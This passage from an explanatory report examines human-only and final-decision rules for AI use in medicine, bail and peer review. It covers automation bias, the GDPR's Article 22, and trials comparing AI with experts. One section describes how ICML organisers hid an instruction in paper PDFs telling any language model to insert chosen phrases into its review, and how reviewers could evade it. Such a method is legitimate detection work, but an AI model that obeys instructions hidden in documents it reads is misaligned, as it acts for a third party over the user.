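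Every human-only rule should forbid a doctor from privately asking a chatbot whether to renew a patient's prescription. The chatbot gives a complete recommendation, with reasons. It may influence the doctor no more than a box that AI software draws on a scan, but a colleague reviewing the case can see the box and allow for it, which isn't possible with a conversation that the record never mentions.

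In the last case, a judge writes down a sentence before opening a score that estimates how likely the offender is to reoffend. The score cannot have influenced what the judge wrote, but if the judge then changes the sentence, the final decision rests partly on AI. A rule could lock the first decision, but the judge would then have to stand by it even after noticing an oversight because of the score, such as a missed conviction. Sending cases where the sentence and the score seriously disagree to a second judge who has not seen the score would avoid this and keep the decision human. The score would still have some influence, since a judge who sees it after every case will learn to anticipate it.

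### Anchoring, automation bias and judging first

The order matters because people who have seen advice rarely judge a case as if they were new to it. Anchoring is the tendency of a first figure or answer to pull later estimates toward it, even when it is plainly irrelevant. In a 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Automation bias, by contrast, depends on trust in the machine, so teaching doctors to distrust an AI system might reduce automation bias without reducing anchoring.

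Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the very experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%.

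A system that gets three in ten mammograms wrong is far worse than a hospital should buy, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often automation bias does harm in practice. But it does show that long experience protects only partly against the bias. A final-decision rule relies on the expert noticing wrong recommendations, and even the very experienced radiologists failed to notice most of them.

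A judge-first protocol tries to prevent this by having the expert study the case and record a decision, perhaps with a level of confidence, before the software shows the AI's answer. The expert then keeps or changes the decision and gives a reason for any change, and the software stores both versions with their times. Under a human-only rule, the AI's answer could be shown only after the decision was final, or be used to call in a second person. Under a final-decision rule, the protocol gives better evidence of judgement than a signature does, because it records what the expert thought before seeing the AI's answer.

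Requiring experts to judge first takes more time. A doctor who must choose a dose before seeing the AI's draft does all the work the draft was meant to save. It also makes experts less receptive to good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who first had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first therefore protects independence, the purpose of a human-only rule, but does not guarantee more accurate decisions.

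### Data protection law and the word "solely"

European data protection law mostly restricts decisions that machines make alone, so courts and regulators there have also had to say how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as the machine's.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the right to human review, allows significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are stricter when the decisions use health data or other sensitive data. The article is worded as an individual right, but the EU's highest court reads it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains.

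Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by hiring someone to click "approve". According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, the guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The report also describes an Austrian ruling that listed signs of real human involvement. The organisation in that case had trained its advisers to assess people independently, had staff check results routinely, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people affected.

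The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, went further. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

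The Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice also feared a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

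After SCHUFA, a human signature at the end of the process is not enough to take a score outside Article 22. The ruling depends on its facts, though. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, stresses that the score counted as a decision because of what the referring court found banks actually did. A hospital could be in a similar position if it buys risk scores from an outside company and its doctors nearly always follow them. But frequent agreement does not prove that the doctors defer to the score. A doctor and an AI system might each approve 95 of every 100 renewals because 95 are sound. Judge-first records would help a court tell whether doctors are deferring, since they show how often the doctor held another view before seeing the score.

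Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company may now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it tells people about them, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides a human review on request.

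The British text, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that phrase must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers could settle some hard cases by making regulations, subject to a vote in Parliament, that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

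The reform changes less in medicine than elsewhere. Fully automated decisions that use health data still need explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in contract or law. An AI system that renewed a British patient's blood-pressure tablets by itself would have to meet one of those conditions and also comply with prescribing laws. A hospital can avoid the restriction by involving a doctor, so what counts as "meaningful" involvement matters more for doctors than for most other professionals.

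Many organisations misjudge that meaning. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably selecting or rejecting job applicants by machine alone without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently. The ICO consulted on new guidance in spring 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later that year and a statutory code of practice after that.

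In the EU, Article 22 remains unchanged for now. The European Commission proposed loosening it for decisions that are necessary for a contract, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the change would have let companies justify automation by the way they had designed their own service, even if a person could have made the decision. The member states' first draft deleted the change, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a German news report.

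The Council of the EU, which represents those governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions several GDPR amendments but none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not adopted its position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the Council, Parliament and Commission must still negotiate the final text.

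### Whether anyone can police a ban

A clinic can switch off boxes, scores and AI-written verdicts in the software it buys. It can also log whether a doctor recorded a decision before opening the risk score. But the logs cover only the clinic's own systems, and a doctor can quickly consult an AI on their own phone.

Signed statements, or attestations, address private chatbot use without detecting it. An expert who has signed one can't claim ignorance of the rule, and a regulator can punish a false statement without first proving how much the chatbot influenced the decision. Disclosure rules, which let experts use AI if they report it, work better with final-decision rules than with bans, because under a ban few experts will disclose AI use when doing so means admitting a breach.

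Audits can look for traces of AI in the finished work, but a sound decision often looks the same whether or not the expert had help. If a doctor's renewals match an AI system's answers, both may simply be right. Auditors learn more from shared mistakes, especially ones a person would be unlikely to make unaided.

Research funders, journals and conferences have tried most of these methods in peer review. They ask scientists to judge one another's proposals and papers, usually in private and on their own computers, so the rules are about as hard to enforce as they would be on a doctor working from home.

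The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, forbade its reviewers in June 2023 to use generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) bases the ban on confidentiality, because reviewers who paste an application into an online tool cannot know where the text will go. Reviewers must sign an agreement that includes the prohibition. They may ask for an exception for technology they need because of a disability, provided they tell the official in charge beforehand. The notice describes no way to detect violations. NIH repeated the ban in 2025, and Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct* notes that federal guidance on research misconduct from August 2026 treats it as still in force.

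The reason for a ban affects how far it should reach. If confidentiality is the only concern, a secure tool removes the objection. The National Science Foundation, another US funder, accordingly forbids reviewers only from uploading material to "non-approved" AI tools (*Notice to Research Community*). If the concern is independent judgement, a secure tool is no better than a public one. Jackson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, defend a complete ban for two medical journals partly because the journals cannot verify which kind of AI model a reviewer has used, and so could not enforce an exception for private ones.

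In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went beyond signed promises and offered reviewers two policies. The strict policy banned large language models, and the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Reviewers stated their preference, and the organisers did not assign the strict policy to anyone who strongly preferred the permissive one, so everyone under the strict policy had accepted it.

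*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how the organisers then checked for language model use. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then inserted an instruction into the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. The odds of a particular pair coming up by chance were below one in ten billion. In tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

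The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI. The organisers deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews showed signs of AI use. ICML requires each submission to nominate a reviewer in return for the reviews it receives. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because their nominated reviewers had broken the rule. These papers had nominated 398 of the 506 reviewers, and the other 108 had no active submission that depended on them. Agarwal and colleagues first published a higher figure than 398 and corrected it on 26 March.

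They estimated the chance that the method wrongly flagged even one review at 1 in 10,000. Missed violations are a far bigger problem, because the trick became public early in the review period and a reviewer could defeat it by removing the hidden text or rewriting the output. The 1% is a share of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers who had promised to use no AI was higher.

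The method also detects AI-written text rather than AI-influenced judgement. A reviewer who asked a chatbot whether the paper's proof was sound, then wrote the review in their own words, would probably have passed, despite receiving the kind of recommendation that a human-only rule is meant to exclude. Another conference in the field, ICLR, instead lets reviewers use language models for 2026 if they disclose it, and makes them responsible for the output.

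Hospitals could not safely copy ICML's use of hidden instructions, because instructions hidden in a patient's record might corrupt the summaries and alerts that other staff rely on. A regulator could instead send a clinic invented cases, chosen because popular AI systems get them wrong in a distinctive way, and check whether the clinic made the same mistakes. This would catch careless copying and make private use of AI riskier, but it would miss a doctor who consulted a chatbot, considered its answer and rejected it.

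## What it means for AI to perform better

A company that asks for an exemption will usually argue that its AI decides better than an expert. This could mean that the AI alone beats an unaided expert, that an expert who sees the AI's advice beats one who does not, or that the AI alone beats an expert who sees its advice. These claims support different exemptions, and one can be true of a system when another is not.

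### A worked example

Suppose 100 patients ask to renew their blood-pressure tablets, and a panel of specialists later determines which of them should get the renewal and which should see a doctor first. An AI system working from the records decides 90 cases correctly, and a doctor working without AI decides 80 correctly. An equally skilled doctor sees the AI's answers and overrides 15 of them. Five overrides correct a mistake by the AI, and ten replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so this doctor ends with 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 correct decisions.

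| Comparison | Correct decisions | Exemption it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with AI advice against unaided doctor | 85 against 80 | Assisted exemption from a human-only rule |
| AI alone against unaided doctor | 90 against 80 | Autonomous exemption, if doctors would otherwise have to work unaided |
| AI alone against doctor with AI advice | 90 against 85 | Autonomous exemption from a final-decision rule |

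Where a final-decision rule applies, doctors may already take the AI's advice, so a company that wants to remove them has to show that the AI alone outperforms doctors who use it (90 correct decisions against 85), not just unaided doctors. Under a human-only rule, the AI alone would add ten correct decisions to the 80 that unaided doctors make now. An exemption that let doctors use AI would add five of those ten and keep a doctor responsible for every patient, so the case for autonomous use would depend on the remaining five.

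When there are only two possible answers, a doctor improves on the AI if more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. If ten of the 15 overrides had been right and five wrong, the doctor would have got 95 cases right, five more than the AI. No doctor could have added more than ten, because the AI made only ten mistakes. If a later version got 99 cases right, a doctor who corrected its one mistake but wrongly overrode it twice would do worse than the AI alone.

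The totals also count every mistake as equally bad. Perhaps the AI's ten mistakes were all renewals for patients who needed a check, while the doctor's ten wrong overrides sent healthy patients to unnecessary appointments. The AI alone would then put ten patients at risk, while the doctor with advice would put five at risk and waste ten appointments. Anyone who thinks a missed check is more than twice as bad as a wasted appointment should prefer the doctor, despite the doctor's lower score. For a patient with failing kidneys, a missed check is far more than twice as bad.

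### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists and sociologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before modern AI. The earliest known comparison dates from 1928, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). To predict how 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois would do, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each one had. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than Burgess's method at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

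In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert. William Grove later collected 136 studies, covering diagnosis, treatment outcomes, parole violations, success in training and much else. He left out studies that let the clinicians skip difficult cases while the formula had to answer all of them. In most of the 136, the clinicians had all the formula's information and more. Even so, the formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie. "Clearly better" meant a gap about as large as 60% against 50% correct.

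The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the method of analysis. Clinicians' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to formulas when the information included their own interviews with the person.

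This is strong evidence about experts working unaided, across many tasks. It gives less support to an autonomous exemption, because some of the formulas needed an expert to supply the inputs. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. But many of the items were the kind of impressions psychiatrists form when they examine a patient. An AI system may likewise make better decisions than a doctor from a patient's record but still need a doctor to produce a good record.

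The studies also provide little evidence about how well clinicians perform with a formula's help. Grove and Meehl rejected the idea that clinicians could simply use both methods, because when the two give different answers to a case that needs one, only one can be followed. But a clinician who sees the formula's answer can still choose when to trust it, and the results then depend on how well the clinician chooses.

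### Experts who see the AI's answer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small, and 0.5 medium.

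People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), although still much better than the person alone.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns, using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

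On this evidence, an assisted exemption usually improves decisions. Requiring a person to make the final decision usually reduces accuracy somewhat when the AI performs better than the person, as in the renewal example. Showing people the AI's reasons or confidence level made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and the gain in those (g = 0.22) could have been due to chance. Many participants were crowdworkers or students rather than licensed experts, and all the AI systems are now several generations old.

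Trials with doctors point the same way, but one also found, surprisingly, that access to a strong AI system hardly helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then a leading model, as well as their usual reference sources. They scored a median of 76%, against 74% for the doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors with access apparently gained little because they did not know how to question GPT-4 or did not believe its answers.

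In a trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2025, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than what to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, did about as well as the model alone, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The same model helped doctors with treatment decisions but gave them no measurable help with diagnosis, which is a reason to grant an assisted exemption for a task rather than for a product. Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already questioned the patient and picked out the facts.

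*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Robert Korom and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI assistance for clinicians treating real patients. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI gave some clinicians a tool that checked their entries in the patient's record and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better afterwards. The tool let clinicians form their own view first, much as a judge-first protocol does.

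### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised evidence on assisted use comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as is normal in Sweden, or with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the low- and medium-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

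The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers aimed to show that AI support was not much worse than standard reading, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just within the limit of 1.20. The trial therefore shows that the new procedure is acceptably safe, but the drop in interval cancers could be due to chance.

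Breast cancer screening with AI support caught 80.5% of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result, was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

Most of the gain came from extra cancers found at screening rather than from fewer cancers missed. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but the percentages imply that screening found about 76 more cancers. Some of those would probably have been found at a later round, when they could have been harder to treat. Others might have been slow, harmless cancers that never caused problems, and women with these gain nothing from early treatment. Two years of follow-up is too short to distinguish the two kinds.

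The trial supports an assisted exemption. It also supports letting AI decide which scans need a second radiologist. This goes beyond advice, because the software's score left most scans with one radiologist instead of two. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial cannot show that AI could clear normal scans alone.

In another design, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan the AI scores above a set level goes to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist picked it out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues in which this design did better than the usual two readings. The design would suit a regulator who wants independent human judgement as well as the AI's contribution, though it saves the radiologists no time.

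### Comparators and test cases

In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Danish researchers tested AI alone on 257,671 old mammograms whose outcomes they knew. Their results show how much the choice of comparison matters. The first radiologist to read a scan caught 63.7% of cancers. The full procedure, which adds a second reading and a further opinion when the two disagree, caught 73.9% with almost the same specificity. The researchers set the AI's cut-off points to match the first radiologist. A company could truthfully advertise a system at that level as equal to a radiologist, but a hospital that replaced the whole procedure with it would catch about ten fewer cancers in every hundred.

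*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, which studied the same population, also shows how a comparison can underestimate the AI. At one of its cut-off points, the AI flagged 1,156 of the cancers that the screening programme had detected, and the first radiologists flagged 1,252. Of the cancers that screening had missed, the AI flagged 117 and the radiologists 39. The totals are close, at 1,273 and 1,291 out of 2,033. But the radiologists had a built-in advantage, because their own suspicions had led to many of the diagnoses. When the AI flagged a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody did a biopsy, and the study counted the AI as wrong unless a cancer appeared within two years.

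An AI system considered for an autonomous exemption should be compared with the care that patients would otherwise get, and the quality of that care can change. If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, unaided doctors will perform worse in five years than they do now, and a comparison made then will make the system look better even if it has not improved.

Test cases can mislead as badly as comparators. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, that radiologists had already read in ordinary screening. Radiologists then read the same scans in a test.

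| Setting | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary screening | 61% | 98% |
| Test, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test, with AI advice | 75% | 86% |

The radiologists in the test caught more cancers and raised far more false alarms, probably because half the scans they saw showed cancer. In the Danish population, only about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer. A screening programme that cleared only 67% of healthy women would call back the other third.

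The AI, which its makers had adjusted for ordinary screening, pulled the radiologists back towards their normal caution. They caught 16 cancers that they would have missed without it and missed 39 that they would have caught, a net loss of 23. In the Swedish trial, which involved real patients and a different system, radiologists found more cancers with AI support, so someone who saw only the test would wrongly conclude that AI advice makes radiologists miss cancers. Favourable results can also mislead. A renewal system that does well on a hundred hand-picked difficult cases might still refer far too many ordinary patients to a doctor.

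### Bail and missing outcomes

In the United States, judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new crime, so no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. This makes it very hard to tell whether an algorithm would have made better decisions.

Suppose an algorithm rates 1,000 defendants as low risk and would release them all. The judge releases 800, of whom 80 miss court. If the 200 detained defendants are like the others, the algorithm's failure rate would also be 10%. But the judge may have detained them because of something missing from the algorithm's data, such as signs of a mental health crisis in the courtroom. If 80 of the 200 would have missed court, the algorithm's failure rate would be 16%. The court's records would be identical in both cases. A test that uses only the released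 defendants will favour the algorithm whenever judges have useful information that it lacks.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look unskilled merely for releasing more people. To estimate the missing outcomes, they used the fact that defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random and that some judges release many more people than others. The outcomes of defendants whom only lenient judges release suggest what would have happened to those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers then extrapolated from this pattern to the people whom hardly any judge releases.

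The judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

These judges already had the algorithm's advice, so on average the result favours an autonomous exemption. But automating every decision would also remove the judges who improve on the algorithm. The judges who did better than the algorithm were similar to their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more importance on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address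 and grew harsher after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had committed a violent crime. A court could therefore record each judge's overrides and restrict overrides by judges who do badly, rather than remove everyone's discretion.

The projection is the weak point of the method, because nobody observed what the people least likely to get bail would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of making the projection and several definitions of misconduct.

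### The Wisconsin pretrial experiment

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who hold first hearings saw an algorithm's risk assessment in half of cases. The algorithm was a simple formula that used the person's age, current charge and criminal record to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit.

Seeing the score had some effect on commissioners' decisions. Among people with the second-highest of six risk scores for new crime, 45% of those whose score the commissioner saw were released without a deposit, against 58% of those whose score the commissioner did not see. But *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of people in the first group and 27% in the second committed a new crime before their case ended. The trial also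 found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The researchers' best guess is that the formula separated risky from safe defendants poorly and that bail itself had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If so, even a perfect algorithm could not have achieved much in this court. A test of accuracy alone would not have shown this, which is a strong argument for trials that measure what happens to people.

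Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) made all three comparisons in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, using interim data on 1,891 of the cases. Commissioners' decisions were no more accurate with the formula's advice than without it. No commissioner handed a case over to the formula, so the researchers had to calculate the best and worst it could have done alone. Where it agreed with the commissioner, the result was the same. Where it would have released someone whom the commissioner had put on bail, they allowed for every possible outcome. Even so, the formula alone would have made clearly more needless demands for bail than the commissioners did.

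The conclusion depends on how bad a needless demand for bail is compared with a wrong release. For missed court dates, the data favoured the commissioners if a needless demand was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not favour the formula at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The researchers then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the commissioners.

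These results seem to contradict the ones from the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, whereas the Wisconsin formula had its own, stricter standard. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it required bail in about 25%. Much of the formula's disadvantage may come from that standard, which a court could adjust. The formula also predicted poorly, so a better one could do well where it failed.

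A review by Dyevre (2026), in *Man and machine*, concludes that AI decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Most of this evidence concerns simple formulas, and Llama 3 was given only a dozen facts about each person. None of these trials tested a current model that can read the whole court file.

### Averages that hide a subgroup

An AI system can perform better on average but worse for the patients who most need care. For example, 10,000 renewals might include 9,500 routine ones and 500 complicated ones.

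| Cases | Doctor correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 routine | 95% | 98% |
| 500 complicated | 90% | 70% |
| All 10,000 | 94.75% | 96.6% |

The AI makes fewer mistakes than the doctor overall (340 versus 525) but more on the complicated cases (150 versus 50). An exemption limited to the routine cases would let the AI decide where it makes fewer mistakes and leave the complicated cases to the doctor, provided there is a reliable way to sort the patients.

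The Wisconsin data show such a difference, as the formula's excess of needless bail was especially large for non-white defendants, although race was not among its inputs. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, the gain held across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are hard to see, AI support raised the share of cancers caught from 60% to 71.1%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

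Subgroup results need large trials. Only a few hundred of the 105,934 Swedish women had cancer, so a result for one rare type comes from few patients. When a company reports no significant difference for a subgroup, the trial may have been too small to detect one. A regulator should ask how large a difference the trial could have missed.

### Inconsistent answers

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single test run can overstate how far anyone can rely on them. In November 2026, Google researchers measured this effect in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and put them to 18 models several times.

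The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Each model got every group right at least once, so they had the ability. About 73% of all wrong answers involved reading images, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This weakness with images matters more for an AI that reads X-rays or photographed pill bottles than for one that reads typed records.

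The figures do not predict error rates in medicine, because the test included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But the method of asking each question repeatedly is still useful there. A patient who renews a prescription every six months uses the system ten times in five years. If each renewal carries an independent 3% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake over those years is about 26%. A test that gives the system each case once would show 97% accuracy but not this cumulative risk.

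Errors that a system makes only some of the time are also easier to manage than errors it makes every time. A clinic could catch most of the intermittent ones by running the system three times on each request and sending the patient to a doctor whenever the answers differ. Repeated runs would not reveal consistent errors, such as ignoring a particular drug interaction. Finding these requires comparing the system's answers with correct ones, on cases like those it will be used for.

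## The argument for an exception where AI is better

Even a reliable finding that AI decides better is not yet a reason to lift a rule. It has to be connected to what the rule is for. Spelled out, the argument for an exception has four premises:

1. The rule exists to protect the people whom the decision affects.
2. In a defined class of cases, using AI gives those people better outcomes.
3. The rule forbids that use.
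4. Lifting the rule for those cases sacrifices nothing else that it protects.

If all four are true, the rule harms the people it was meant to protect when it applies to those cases, and the state should exempt such cases. Routine renewals of prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets might be one such class of cases. The rule would still apply to all others.

### The case its proponents make

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, defends this argument for government decisions in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He builds on a 2020 article by Aziz Huq, who found none of the possible grounds for a right to a human decision sufficient. Coglianese argues that if machines work better in the ways that matter, there is at least a prima facie case (one that stands until someone answers it) against a right to a worse decision by a person. Many complaints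 about machines, such as that they are black boxes, also apply to people. Police officers stop people in the street without giving written reasons, and a defendant may find a courtroom as baffling as any algorithm. *Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance*, a 2024 chapter by Coglianese and the law professor Orly Lobel, goes further and suggests that constitutional values may give the public a claim to have government use AI.

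Woods, in *Robophobia*, attributes the law's resistance to a bias against machines. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut the programme down. Crashes with human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year and brought no comparable response. Woods thinks policymakers should always ask what the alternative to the machine is. He would even give the job to a machine by default, unless someone makes the case for a person. This change would matter most where there is little evidence, which is also where a mistaken exemption is hardest to spot.

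In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe (2024) are more careful about when resistance to algorithms is a mistake. Preferring a person appears to be a serious mistake if the algorithm is known to do better, though there may be a good reason to favour the person in a particular case. If nobody knows which does better, the preference may or may not be a mistake, and if people do better, it seems sensible. Legislators who wrote therapy laws in 2025 were mostly in the second situation, where nobody knew which did better.

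Sunstein and Gaffe also list causes of the aversion to algorithms, some of which should worry a regulator more than others. One is that people forgive a human's mistake more readily than a machine's, which is a poor reason to keep a rule. Another is the belief that experts know things an algorithm does not, which is sometimes true and can be tested. A third is the wish to control one's own life. Better outcomes do not satisfy that wish, but the wish is a stronger reason to let each patient choose than to impose a ban, which also binds patients who would choose the AI.

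Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, goes further than permitting AI. She proposes a right to demand it and a duty to use it wherever it outperforms people, and thinks the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. Her precedent is aviation, where airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they have accurate instruments and are on autopilot. But holding an altitude has a single measurable goal, and the pilots remain in the cockpit. A duty also needs stronger evidence than a permission, because if every clinic had to use AI for prescription renewals, there would soon be no doctors' decisions left to compare it with. A clinic that is merely allowed to use AI can go back to doctors if its patients do badly.

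### What the rule is for and what it forbids

The first premise is false for some rules. The National Institutes of Health banned AI in grant review to protect confidentiality, and that reason would still apply even if a chatbot judged applications better than scientists do.

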